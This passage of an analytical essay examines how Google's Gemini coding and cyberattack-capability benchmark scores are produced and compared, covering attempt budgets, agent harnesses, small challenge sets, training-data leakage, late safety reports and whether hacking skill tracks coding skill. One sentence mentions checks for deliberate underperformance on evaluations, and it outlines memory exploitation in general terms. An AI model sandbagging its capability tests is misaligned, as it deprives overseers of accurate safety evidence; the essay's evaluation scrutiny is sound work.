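| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.9% | 60.3% | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6% | 67.2% | 7.6 |

Allowing several attempts instead of one roughly doubled the score of 1.5 Flash. The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking, since 2.5 Flash with several attempts scored slightly higher than 2.5 Pro with one. The extra attempts removed between 11% and 22% of each model's failures.

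The number of attempts allowed affects how fast progress seems to be. Google's chart of coding progress in the June report uses multiple-attempt scores, but the later scores for 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro are single-attempt. Comparing 3 Pro's 76.2% with 2.5 Pro's multiple-attempt score of 67.2% would suggest an improvement of 9 points. With single attempts for both, the improvement is 16.6 points.

The "multiple attempts" rule for coding tasks is stricter than the one Google uses for hacking challenges. The model may produce several candidate repairs, but it has to choose one to submit without seeing the tests used to grade it. In a hacking challenge, finding the flag shows that an attempt worked. If the model writes five repairs and only one is right, the task counts as solved only if it submits that one, whereas the cyber rule would count it as solved either way. A count of SWE-bench tasks solved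 at least once would therefore be at least as high as the multiple-attempt figure, and probably higher.

A "pass@1" label doesn't always mean that the model made only one attempt. Google wrote in the preview model card that its 2.5 Pro scores were pass@1 unless otherwise indicated, but also that its SWE-bench harness made several attempts and used the model's own judgement to choose between them. This probably explains why the card's figures, 63.8% for the March version and 63.2% for the May version, are higher than the single-attempt 59.6% in June, which could otherwise look like a decline in the model.

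Google also averages scores over several runs on smaller benchmarks, according to its *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3 Deep Think. Averaging makes the estimate more reliable but, unlike allowing extra attempts, doesn't raise the expected score.

### Which benchmark is most like a CTF challenge

Of the coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench most resembles a capture-the-flag challenge. In both, the model runs commands in a container to reach a goal without being given the steps, and a program marks the result as a pass or a fail. Many of the same abilities help in both, such as finding files, writing short scripts and recovering from errors. A third of the tasks in InterCode-CTF test general skills of this kind.

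The resemblance is weaker for harder hacking challenges. In the graphene task, the model has permission to open the data file and knows what a correct answer should contain. A player attacking a server has neither advantage, and first has to find out what is blocking access to the information.

SWE-sweep is closer in this respect, because the model has to find mistakes that a programmer overlooked. Finding bugs by reading unfamiliar code is a large part of security research. However, most bugs have no security consequences, and the model also has to repair the ones it finds. An attacker needs only one useful flaw, whereas the SWE-sweep score depends on how many bugs the model repairs, and each project contains 41 on average. A model could excel at finding the most dangerous flaw in a project and still score under 5%.

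Contest problems are probably the least similar to the cyber evaluations. They can require difficult reasoning, but they don't give the model a system to explore by running commands. FrontierSWE 2 has more in common with end-to-end attack challenges than with ordinary CTF challenges, since the model has to keep track of a long task with many parts. Because it gives partial credit, it is more informative than an all-or-nothing attack test when models are still far from finishing.

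### When the scores came out

Google uses coding scores to promote its models, so it normally publishes them at launch, while cyber results have often taken longer. The timkellogg.me page with Gemini 3 Pro's scores is dated 18 November 2025, the day the model came out. Gemini 4 Carbon's scores came even earlier relative to its release. Franzen (2026) noted in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* that Google announced the model with industry-leading benchmark results nearly two weeks before general release.

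The longest public dispute over such a delay concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google launched it in late March 2025, saying it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no model card or other safety report. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this appeared to break several public promises.

Google agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include tests of dangerous capabilities, as far as disclosing them was responsible. Google made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul commitment allowed companies to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the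 public benefit.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". Google had first given Nolan and Kahn this answer on 2 April, and a week later there was still no card. Google did not answer their questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected that nobody would accept a car or plane that went on sale before the maker had looked into its safety. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy organisation, said that companies unable to keep their own voluntary commitments were releasing models too quickly. He wanted lawmakers to set enforceable transparency rules if the failures continued. OpenAI had also published a safety report for its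 Deep Research tool weeks late that year.

Wachter's comparison is only partly fair, because Google said it had tested the model, and only the published evidence was missing. The parts of the White House promise that Nolan and Kahn quoted also contain no deadline. Google called the March version "experimental" and said it publishes a full technical report after a model family becomes generally available. But the public could already use the model, and a report is much less useful to them if it comes after they have started.

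Google had published the card by 9 May, when it updated the card to cover a new version of the model. The delay was therefore between two and about six weeks. The full technical report followed in June.

According to the card, Gemini 2.5 Pro had met the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, and Google was preparing to test its models more often and speed up its work on safeguards. For the first weeks after launch, people outside Google could see that the model was much better at coding but not that it had met this threshold.

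Google also said in the card that it had not expected 2.5 Pro to reach a critical capability level because its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence about the next generation. Google could therefore defend releasing 2.5 Pro without waiting for the complete results. But this reasoning depends on fairly steady progress, and because progress might not be steady, there is good reason to publish the new results quickly.

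Google published the cyber results for the May version much sooner. The version's model number refers to 6 May, and Google updated the card three days later. Google had repeated only some of the cyber tests and relied on the March version's results for the rest.

Later releases have a mixed record. Google published its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro in the same month it released the model. According to Mowshowitz, in February 2026 it released a major upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think with impressive benchmark results but no safety results. Google said the upgrade did not trigger the requirements of its Frontier Safety Framework, but that it had done extra safety testing and would share the results soon. Mowshowitz welcomed the testing but disagreed that it was optional. The upgrade turned out to be a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro.

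Gemini 4 Argon was a clear improvement on 2.5 Pro. Dragan and Popa published Argon's cyber result 13 days after the announcement, around the time paying customers got the model. Google still has not published a result for Carbon on its own cyber scenarios.

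## Whether scores from different Gemini generations can be compared

In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote that the model solved nearly twice as many hard key skills challenges as the Gemini 2.5 models. But in an appendix fourteen pages later, it warned that its testing methods prevent "a strict apples-to-apples comparison" with earlier models.

Google changes the test conditions because it cares more about measuring its newest models accurately than about keeping the test constant, since older models are further from a critical capability level. That is sensible for a safety decision, because testers who withheld a useful tool for consistency might miss a dangerous ability. But it also means a higher score can come from a better model, a better harness or more attempts.

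### What changed between the tests

Google gave these conditions for the key skills benchmark:

| Model | Attempts per challenge | Steps per attempt | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro | 10 to 30 | 40 | Standard |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 40 | Standard |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 40 | Standard |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 50 on hard challenges, 32 to 46 on others | 40 | Standard |
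| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | More than 40 | Standard, plus web search, Python on Windows and a reader for long files on Linux |

The standard tools were PowerShell on Windows machines, and Bash and Python on Linux machines.

Google listed a larger attempt budget among 3 Pro's advantages. Its budget was larger than those of the 2.0 models and Deep Think, but not those of 2.5 Pro (100 attempts) or 2.5 Flash (200). The number of attempts therefore probably did not help 3 Pro solve more hard challenges than the 2.5 models (11 versus six).

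The other changes did favour 3 Pro. Web search may have mattered most, because some challenges require an exploit for a known flaw, and security researchers often publish detailed descriptions of such flaws. 3 Pro could look these up, while 2.5 Pro had to rely on what it had learned in training. Real attackers can search the web, so the newer test is more realistic, and the older score may understate what an attacker could have done with 2.5 Pro.

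Google could separate the effect of the model from that of the test conditions by running 2.5 Pro on the 12 hard challenges with 3 Pro's tools, step limit and 75 attempts per challenge, or 900 attempts in total. If 2.5 Pro then solved eight, for example, the new conditions would account for two of the five extra challenges and the model for the other three.

### What extra attempts do to a score

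Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving a challenge on one try. It fails all of *N* independent tries with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so it solves the challenge at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Chance on one try | 10 tries | 30 tries | 75 tries | 100 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 31% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 78% | 87% | 98% |
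| 10% | 65% | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A challenge that a model solves on 2% of attempts will usually count as unsolved if the model gets 10 attempts and almost always count as solved if it gets 200. The model's single-attempt score on the challenge is 2% in both cases.

Google's rule can also rank a less reliable model higher. A model that always solves six of 12 challenges and never solves the rest scores six no matter how many attempts it gets. Another model that solves each of the 12 on only 2% of attempts will score about nine if it gets 75 attempts at each.

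Extra attempts usually help less than the formula suggests, because a model can often solve some tasks easily and others not at all. Turtayev and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o one attempt at each of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks, and it solved 26. With ten attempts at each, it solved 43. If every attempt at every task had a 31% chance of success, it would have solved about 83.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show a similar pattern. Google reported that the model solved six hard challenges in June 2025, with a budget of 30 to 50 attempts per challenge, and reported the same score in November with a budget of 100. If the model had a 2% chance per attempt on each of the six remaining challenges, it should have solved about five of them in 100 attempts. Its actual chances on most of them were probably much lower, so a few more attempts would not have closed the gap with 3 Pro.

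The comparison with the 2.0 models is less reliable, because they had as few as ten attempts. Google could correct for this without running new tests. If 2.5 Pro solved a challenge three times in 100 attempts, ten of those attempts chosen at random would include a success 27% of the time. Repeating this calculation for every challenge would estimate 2.5 Pro's score with ten attempts per challenge.

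Google already does something similar for its test of machine learning research. It ran each task 24 times, repeatedly drew samples of 16 runs, and used the best result in each sample to estimate the score and its uncertainty. For the cyber challenges, it published only the number solved. Publishing the number of successful attempts on each challenge would be far more useful, because outsiders could then calculate the score for any smaller number of attempts.

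### How little 12 challenges can show

Even under identical conditions, 12 challenges are too few to measure a modest improvement. Suppose 3 Pro solved the six hard challenges that the 2.5 models had solved, plus five more. An exact paired test would use only the five challenges on which the results differ. If the models were equally capable, each of those five would be equally likely to favour either model.

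If the two models were equally capable, the chance of all five favouring 3 Pro would be 1 in 32, and the chance of all five favouring the same model, whichever it was, would be 1 in 16. This second figure is the *p*-value, about 0.06, which is slightly above the 0.05 threshold that researchers often use.

With scores of six and 11, the only other possible overlap is that 3 Pro solved all six challenges that the 2.5 models failed, but failed one that they solved. The *p*-value would then be about 0.13.

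The two shortcuts also matter more here than for the raw score. Without them, 3 Pro solved nine challenges. In the most favourable case, the models would then differ on three challenges, all in 3 Pro's favour, and the *p*-value would be 0.25, which is weak evidence that the models differ.

The test estimates whether the difference would carry over to other hard challenges of the same kind. If the 12 challenges were a random sample of such challenges, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be 21% to 79% for a score of six and 62% to almost 100% for a score of 11. These intervals overlap. Experts selected the challenges, so the real uncertainty about other attacks is probably larger.

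The models may differ in capability even though the statistical result is weak. Outside testing and coding scores also suggest that 3 Pro is more capable than 2.5 Pro, but we can't tell from the 12 challenges alone whether the improvement is small or very large.

Larger sets and larger gaps are much more convincing. The experimental 2.0 Flash solved nine of the 48 challenges above the most basic level, and 2.5 Pro solved 27. Even if the two models had solved no challenges in common, the *p*-value would be about 0.004. A lucky choice of challenges clearly doesn't explain the difference, though the larger attempt budget could explain part of it.

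Gemini 4 Argon's result is also hard to attribute to luck. According to Dragan and Popa, it solved all 12 of Google's scenarios, while the previous generation solved five. If both models faced the same scenarios, they differed on seven, all in Argon's favour, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.016. But a difference in tools or attempts could produce the same result, and the test can't rule that out.

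### The same model in a better agent

Turtayev and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much a harness can change a cyber score. In December 2024 their agent reached 95% on InterCode-CTF, where Gemini 1.0 had scored just under 30% in Google's test. The two tests used slightly different sets of tasks, but that difference accounts for almost none of the gap.

Some of it may come from the models, since the agent ran on OpenAI's. But Turtayev and colleagues also tested one of these, GPT-4o, in several setups:

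| Setup | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| Simple agent, one attempt | 26 |
| Simple agent, ten attempts | 43 |
| Agent that writes down a thought before each command | About 71 |
| Best agent with GPT-4o in every role, five attempts | 79 |

The same model solved three times as many tasks in the best setup as in the first. In Google's results, the number of tasks solved rose from 28 of 76 with Gemini 1.0 Ultra to 62 with 1.5 Pro. A better agent and a few more attempts can therefore raise scores as much as a new generation of model.

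Many of the improvements were simple. The first agent could take ten actions and saw only its last five commands, with at most 500 characters of output from each. It often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. The researchers gave it a full history, longer outputs and more turns. They also installed programs that the model had tried to use, including a ready-made tool for attacking weak RSA encryption, which was the subject of several puzzles.

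They then removed or changed one part of their best agent at a time:

| Change | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for ordinary steps | 71 |
| Original method of reading the model's commands | 73 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra programs | 78 |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| Planning by GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 |

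Using a smaller model caused the largest drop, so the model clearly mattered. But the best agent running GPT-4o-mini, with the stronger o1-preview still doing the planning, solved far more tasks than the simple agent running GPT-4o. The drops can't be added up to show exactly how much each improvement contributed, because one improvement can compensate for the absence of another. For example, a model without a plan can still succeed if it has enough turns to recover from a bad start.

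The eight-task drop from changing how the software read commands is especially relevant to Gemini. A model may know the right command but write it in a form that the harness can't use. In Google's recent tests, the harness returns the error and allows up to five tries, so a badly formed command doesn't immediately waste a step. If the older tests lacked this feature, some of their failures were due to formatting rather than a lack of hacking ability.

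InterCode-CTF tasks are short, so these results don't show how much a better agent would help with a multi-stage attack. It could help less if the model lacks a necessary skill, or more because a long attack gives poor memory and planning more chances to cause failure. Either way, an old Gemini score is best read as a lower bound on what the model could do.

### Answers in the training data

Solutions in the training data favour newer models, because more solutions will have appeared online by the time Google trains those models. This is a particular risk for InterCode-CTF, because its creators put the task file in a public code repository.

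While working on one task, Turtayev and colleagues' agent visited the website address of a different task and found that task's flag. The agent had not been given the address, so the model may well have remembered it from training. The researchers suggested that such exposure might explain why GPT models scored higher than Gemini models even with simple agents, but still thought that most of their improvement was genuine.

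The key skills challenges are private, which largely protects them from this problem. Web search is also less of a concern, since there should be no published solutions for 3 Pro to find. 3 Pro could search for information about the software involved, but an attacker could do the same.

Private challenges can still become too familiar to the testers. Google ran several versions of 3 Pro on the benchmark during development. If its staff improved the harness after watching models fail on some challenges, the harness might suit those challenges better than new ones. There is no evidence that this inflated the score, but testing each generation on a few new challenges would help rule it out.

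Deliberate underperformance by a model would distort comparisons as well, but Google's automated checks found no sign of it in Gemini 3 Pro.

### Linking an old test to a new one

Rodriguez and colleagues compared their method to measuring inflation. Statisticians follow the price of a basket of goods, and the researchers proposed following the cost of a "basket" of typical cyberattacks as AI improves. They expected to update the basket as attacks changed.

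Google's tests have changed between Gemini generations, much as the basket of goods used to measure inflation changes when products such as smartphones appear. When statisticians replace an item in the basket, they can record the prices of the old and new items in the same month and use the overlap to join the two series. Google also has overlapping results, since it tested 2.5 Pro on the three early sets and on version 1 of the key skills benchmark, and 3 Pro on the hard part of version 1 and on version 2.

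But the second overlap is almost useless for connecting the two series of scores. 3 Pro solved almost all of the earlier set and none of version 2, so version 2 is clearly harder, but we can't tell by how much. A model that scored about half on both sets would have connected them much better.

Measuring how much effort or money a model needs for a long attack would avoid some of this difficulty. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, wants the next benchmarks to do this, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). He said Armadin's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it benefits if customers find the public tests inadequate, but Google's experience with its early sets supports his complaint.

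If an attempt costs $5 and succeeds 2% of the time, each success costs $250 on average. If a newer model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, that average falls to $50. The average cost per success means the same thing whether testers run 75 attempts or 200, although more attempts give a better estimate. It would also fit Google's aim of estimating how much a model saves an attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed recording success rates and completion times for this purpose.

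Cost per success still depends on the harness and the difficulty of the challenge. It is also undefined when a model never succeeds, so it would not have helped with Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero on version 2.

### Checking the Argon result

No outside group appears to have repeated Google's test of Argon on the 12 scenarios. Independent replication matters more than usual here because the reported jump is large and contributed to Google's conclusion that it could not rule out a critical capability level.

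The outside testing covered in Google's report on Argon is unlikely to fill this gap if the testers chose their own methods, as they did for Gemini 3 Pro. A finding that Argon is very capable would support Google's general conclusion, but it wouldn't confirm that Argon solves 12 scenarios compared with its predecessor's five. Somebody would have to run both models on the same scenarios, with the same tools and number of attempts, to confirm that.

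Independent replication is useful mainly for catching honest mistakes. A faulty scenario might let a model reach the flag without completing the attack, as two version 1 challenges partly did for 3 Pro, and an outside expert might notice a shortcut that Google's staff had missed. Deliberate exaggeration is a smaller concern. Google has little reason to overstate how dangerous its model is, because a high score brings extra scrutiny and a stricter verdict. But Google also promotes Argon to cyber defenders, so a high score has some commercial value.

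Publishing the scenarios would make replication easy but also let later models train on the solutions. A trusted outside laboratory could run them privately and publish the number of attempts and successes, along with any shortcuts. Axios reported that American federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to establish a classified process for measuring what frontier models can do. Government testing would provide an independent check without exposing the scenarios, but if the results were also classified, the public would still have to take them on trust.

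### Which comparisons hold up

A comparison between generations is most reliable when both models faced the same challenges with similar attempt budgets and the gap between them is large. Similar tools matter too if the aim is to compare the models and not the whole systems. The main comparisons in Google's series meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Comparison | Change in score | Main problem | What we can conclude |
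|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Ultra to 1.5 Pro, in-house set | 3 to 4 of 13 | Tiny difference | Nothing about progress |
| 1.0 Ultra to 1.5 Pro, InterCode-CTF | 28 to 62 of 76 | Public tasks, possible harness changes | Google's system improved greatly, the model by an unknown amount |
| 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, key skills version 1 | 9 to 27 of 48 | Larger attempt budget, larger kind of model | A real improvement, but probably less than threefold |
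| 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro, hard part of version 1 | 6 to 11 of 12 | Better tools, few challenges | Probably a real improvement of unknown size |
| Previous generation to Argon, Google's scenarios | 5 to 12 of 12 | No independent replication | A large improvement if the conditions were similar |
| 3 Pro to Argon, simulated attacks | 0 of 13 to 12 of 12 | Possibly different challenges | A very large improvement if the sets are the same |

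Of these comparisons, the one between 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro is the strongest evidence that progress occurred, because it uses 48 private challenges, but it is less reliable for measuring how much. The comparison between 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro is stronger in one respect, because 3 Pro succeeded with fewer attempts, but it uses only 12 challenges and gave 3 Pro web search.

Google could make scores easier to compare across generations by testing each new model twice. The first test would determine the safety verdict, using the best available tools and as many attempts as necessary. The second would use a fixed harness, a fixed attempt limit and the full set of 48 challenges. Models would eventually solve nearly all of these challenges, but if Google ran two or three generations on both the old and new challenges before then, it could join the results into one series.

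## Whether cyber scores rise with coding scores

Gemini's coding and cyber scores both rose greatly between 2023 and 2026. One explanation is that models get better at hacking mainly because they get better at programming. If so, developers who improve a model's coding would also improve its hacking, whether or not they meant to.

### The byproduct argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

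1. Coding scores and cyber scores both rise from one Gemini release to the next.
2. Programming and hacking need the same skills.
3. The cyber gains did not need special cyber training.
4. Therefore, coding scores predict cyber scores.

If hacking needed different skills from coding, cyber and coding scores could have risen together by coincidence. If special training could raise cyber scores on its own, a model might become much more dangerous without any change in its coding scores.

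The best argument that cyber scores rise with coding scores comes from how early models failed. Gemini 2.0 Flash often lost hacking challenges through faulty commands and repeated mistakes, which would have ruined a programming task too. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to reason for longer and to use tools over many steps. Those improvements were general, not specific to hacking, yet 2.5 Pro solved three times as many key skills challenges as 2.0 Flash and scored nearly three times as high on SWE-bench Verified.

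*The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Chris Meserole's written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, comes close to arguing that cyber scores rise with coding scores. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Google. He wrote that the newest models' cyber capabilities follow a long trend and should not have surprised anyone. He also stressed that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did extremely well on cyber tests, are general-purpose models.

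For coding, Meserole relied on a forecast from early 2025 that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models in early 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos then scored 93%, so the forecast was fairly accurate.

Meserole's cyber evidence is weaker. An AI agent found a flaw in the database program SQLite in 2024, researchers at Berkeley found 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source projects in spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20 that summer. These counts depend on how much software each team searched and how much computing power it used, so they don't measure how fast the models improved. Meserole argued that both trends had continued, but not that one predicts the other.

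The *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta's safety report on its coding model CWM, says that strong coding models might be able to automate cyber tasks and gives this as a reason for testing them.

### The two series side by side

No benchmark covers every Gemini generation, so the table compares pairs of releases on benchmarks that have scores for both. DeepSWE v1.1 consists of long software engineering tasks, and ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The HumanEval scores come from Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5.

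| Releases | Coding | Cyber | Which rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Ultra to 1.5 Pro | HumanEval: 74.4% to 84.1% | InterCode-CTF: 28 to 62 of 76 | Both |
| 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified: 22.3% to 21.4% | In-house set: most of the rise from 4 to 11 of 13 | Cyber only |
| 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro | SWE-bench Verified: 21.4% to 59.6% | Key skills version 1: 9 to 27 of 48 | Both |
| 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro | SWE-bench Verified: 59.6% to 76.2% | Hard part of version 1: 6 to 11 of 12 | Both |
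| 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | SWE-bench Verified: 76.2% to 80.6% | An increase, with no count | Both |
| 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | DeepSWE v1.1: 65.3% to 73.7% | No material increase, with no count | Coding only |
| 3.1 Pro to 4 Argon | No shared test | Google's scenarios: probably 5 to 12 of 12 | Cyber, coding unknown |
| 4 Argon to 4 Carbon | Terminal-Bench 4.0: 57.1% to 65.2% | ExploitGym: 42.0% to 54.8% | Both |

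Google published enough data to tell whether cyber and coding scores rose or fell in seven of these eight steps, and both rose in five of the seven. This moderately supports the first premise, but the tools and attempt budgets for the cyber tests also changed.

The cyber and coding scores may not actually diverge between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0, because the 2.0 coding score is for the small Flash model. If the larger 2.0 Pro was clearly better at coding than 1.5 Pro, both scores rose.

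The difference between the two Flash models is more interesting because Google released them only three weeks apart. The DeepSWE figures come from Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, which reproduces Google's launch results. In the model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind wrote that 3.8 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in the areas that the Frontier Safety Framework covers, which include cyberattacks. But "material" is a judgement, and Google might not have counted one more solved scenario as a material increase.

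The step from Argon to Carbon is the best documented, because Google DeepMind published percentages for both models on two coding benchmarks and three cyber benchmarks:

- CWE-Bench tests whether a model can repair security flaws. Carbon scored 71.0% and Argon 68.0%.
- SEC-bench Pro tests whether it can find weak points in complex software. Carbon scored 88.2% and Argon 83.4%.
- ExploitGym gives the model an input that triggers a flaw. The model then has to build an attack that does real damage, such as opening files without permission or running its own code. Carbon scored 54.8% and Argon 42.0%.

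Carbon also beat Argon on both coding benchmarks, as expected under the byproduct argument. But it did better on 15 of the 16 tests in the table with scores for both models, including tests of office work and image understanding. The exception was a mathematics benchmark. The step from Argon to Carbon is therefore no more evidence that coding skill drives cyber skill than that Google made a better model overall.

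### Trends, floors and ceilings

Two scores that both rise over time will be correlated even if neither has anything to do with the other. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers move together. It runs from −1, when one always falls as the other rises, through 0 to 1, when they rise together along a straight line. These invented scores for five releases show the problem:

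| Release | Coding | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 15 |
| C | 45 | 35 |
| D | 65 | 40 |
| E | 70 | 60 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.92, but the correlation between their changes is −1. Whenever one score jumps by 20, the other rises by only 5, so predicting a jump in the cyber score from a jump in the coding score would have been wrong every time.

Correlating changes in cyber and coding scores is better than correlating the scores themselves, but this can't be done with Google's figures. Only four steps from one Gemini model to the next have both cyber and coding figures, and each uses a different cyber test.

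Tests that are too hard or too easy can hide a real connection. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.6% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 22.3% for 1.5 Pro, and also did far better on the in-house set. But the number of Hack The Box challenges solved rose only from zero to one, so coding and hacking would seem unrelated if SWE-bench Verified and Hack The Box were the only tests compared.

Cyber scores can also stop rising with coding ability at the top of the scale. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it found that no public test of exploitation was hard enough to capture the model's abilities. According to Meserole, Mythos was also the first model to complete every task in Cybench, a widely used set of 40 professional-level CTF challenges. A successor that also completes all 40 will show no improvement on Cybench, however much its coding has improved.

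Benchmark choice can also make the cyber and coding score series look more alike than they are. Laboratories tend to drop a test once new models stop improving on it, and Google has done so with both hacking and coding tests. Scores are still rising on most of the remaining tests, so both published series will usually rise whether or not the abilities are connected.

### What hacking adds to programming

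An attacker has to do several things that a programmer rarely does. The attacker must start with reconnaissance, because nobody provides a description of the target, and must stay hidden throughout. Turning a flaw into an attack, which is called exploitation, also requires a detailed understanding of what the computer is doing underneath the code.

*ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes exploitation as requiring low-level reasoning, for example about how a program lays out its memory. A program might reserve space for a 64-character name without checking the length of what a visitor types. If a visitor types 200 characters, the extra ones overwrite whatever is stored next to the name. Usually the program crashes. To take control of it, an attacker has to work out exactly what is stored in the neighbouring memory and choose the extra characters to match.

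Ordinary coding benchmarks test little of this. HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified both use Python, which manages memory automatically, so programmers can write it without knowing where data is stored.

Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on operational security, the skill least like coding, and poorly on both exploitation and reconnaissance, so Gemini's cyber skills didn't simply develop in order of how close they are to programming. Google hasn't published a breakdown by skill for later models, so we can't say exactly when Gemini improved on each.

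But two abilities came late. One is carrying out a multi-stage attack, which Gemini 3 Pro still could not do even though it had nearly mastered the separate skills. A benchmark of long coding projects, such as FrontierSWE 2, may predict this ability better than one of short tasks.

The other is exploitation of real software. The first ExploitGym results, which traeai reposted, came from seven combinations of a model and an agent. Each combination had two hours per task, with safety filters switched off. Of the 898 tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 (6%) and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also far behind GPT-5.4.

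Meserole gives SWE-bench Verified scores of around 80% for GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Despite similar coding scores, GPT-5.4 succeeded at exploitation more than three times as often as Opus 4.6. Part of this gap may be because the researchers paired the models with different agents. SWE-bench Verified scores may also be too close to the benchmark's ceiling to separate these models.

This can happen even if hacking depends heavily on coding skill. Consider a simplified attack that works only if the model both writes correct code and understands the target's memory:

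| Correct code | Correct understanding of memory | Attack works |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% |

Better coding raises the success rate from 5% to 9%. Better understanding of memory then raises it to 45%, with no change in coding. A model needs both skills, but after a certain point the coding score mostly measures a skill that no longer limits its success.

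Gemini's own ExploitGym results may show a jump of this kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on well under 6% of tasks, while Argon scored 42.0% in Google's table. If the tasks and rules were the same, Argon's success rate was at least seven times as high. SWE-bench Verified could not have shown an increase that large, because 3.1 Pro had already solved four-fifths of its problems.

### Google's security training

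The premise that cyber gains need no special training is plausible for Gemini 2.5, since the training changes Google described for it were general. It is much less plausible for the models Google released from July 2026 onward.

Popa and Flynn describe how Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber from the ordinary 3.5 Flash. Google used its database of more than 700,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software and over ten years of results from OSS-Fuzz, its project for automatically finding bugs in such software. The model learned to use professional security tools and to read projects with millions of lines of code.

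The ordinary 3.5 Flash still did well, which supports the byproduct argument. In the test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, it found 85% as many confirmed issues as the security version, and 11 more issues than Claude Opus 4.6.

Coding scores were a less reliable guide to results in the Big Sleep team's test of hard-to-find vulnerabilities. Someone relying on them would probably have expected the newer general-purpose 3.6 Flash to do best, but the security version clearly beat both it and 3.5 Flash. On this task, security training improved results more than Google's next general update did.

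Doshi and Popa wrote that the next pair of models, 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber, share the same core, and attributed some of the coding gains to "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity". This reverses the usual explanation, in which better coding ability improves cyber performance.

Coding scores could still predict cyber scores in that case, since the same training would raise both. But the prediction would hold only while Google kept using similar training. If a later model's coding improved for some other reason, such as more practice at designing websites, its cyber scores might barely change.

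According to Google DeepMind, 3.8 Flash showed no material increase in the areas covered by the safety framework, which is surprising given this training. One possible reason is that Google concentrated on defence. Doshi and Popa said they prioritised repairing flaws over exploiting them for the Cyber version. Repairing flaws is mostly ordinary programming, so practising it could improve coding without improving attack skills much. Coding scores may therefore be a better guide to how well a model fixes flaws than to how well it attacks.

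Specialist training doesn't always beat general ability. 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 47.2% on CWE-Bench in September 2026, while the much larger Carbon scored 71.0% in Google's later table. The comparison is uncertain because the best rival model in September scored 47.8%, while every model in the later table scored at least 58%. The newer models may be better, or the test conditions may have changed.

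Google presented Gemini 4 as a security model from the start. Kavukcuoglu announced Argon as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. According to Deutscher's *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), Google reported that Carbon's ability to write secure code had more than doubled. Google's Chrome team also found Carbon more than ten times as good as another laboratory's large model at producing high-quality patches.

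Google attributed the gains in Gemini 3.8 to security training less than a month before it announced Argon, so Gemini 4 probably had some security training too, although a stated purpose doesn't prove it. The third premise is therefore weakest for Argon, the model with the largest jump in Google's attack scenarios.

Google could fairly easily test whether cyber scores rise with coding scores by publishing coding scores for 3.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash Cyber. If the two models had the same coding scores but different cyber scores, outsiders would know that cyber capability can change without a change in coding scores.

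### A worked example with four models

The argument should also work between companies, so that the models with the best coding scores have the best cyber scores. The table in which Google DeepMind compares Carbon with other models gives ExploitGym scores for four of them, two from Google and one each from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Model | ExploitGym | FrontierSWE 2 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
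| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.8% (1st) | 61.2% (3rd) | 65.2% (1st) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% (2nd) | 65.5% (1st) | 59.1% (3rd) |
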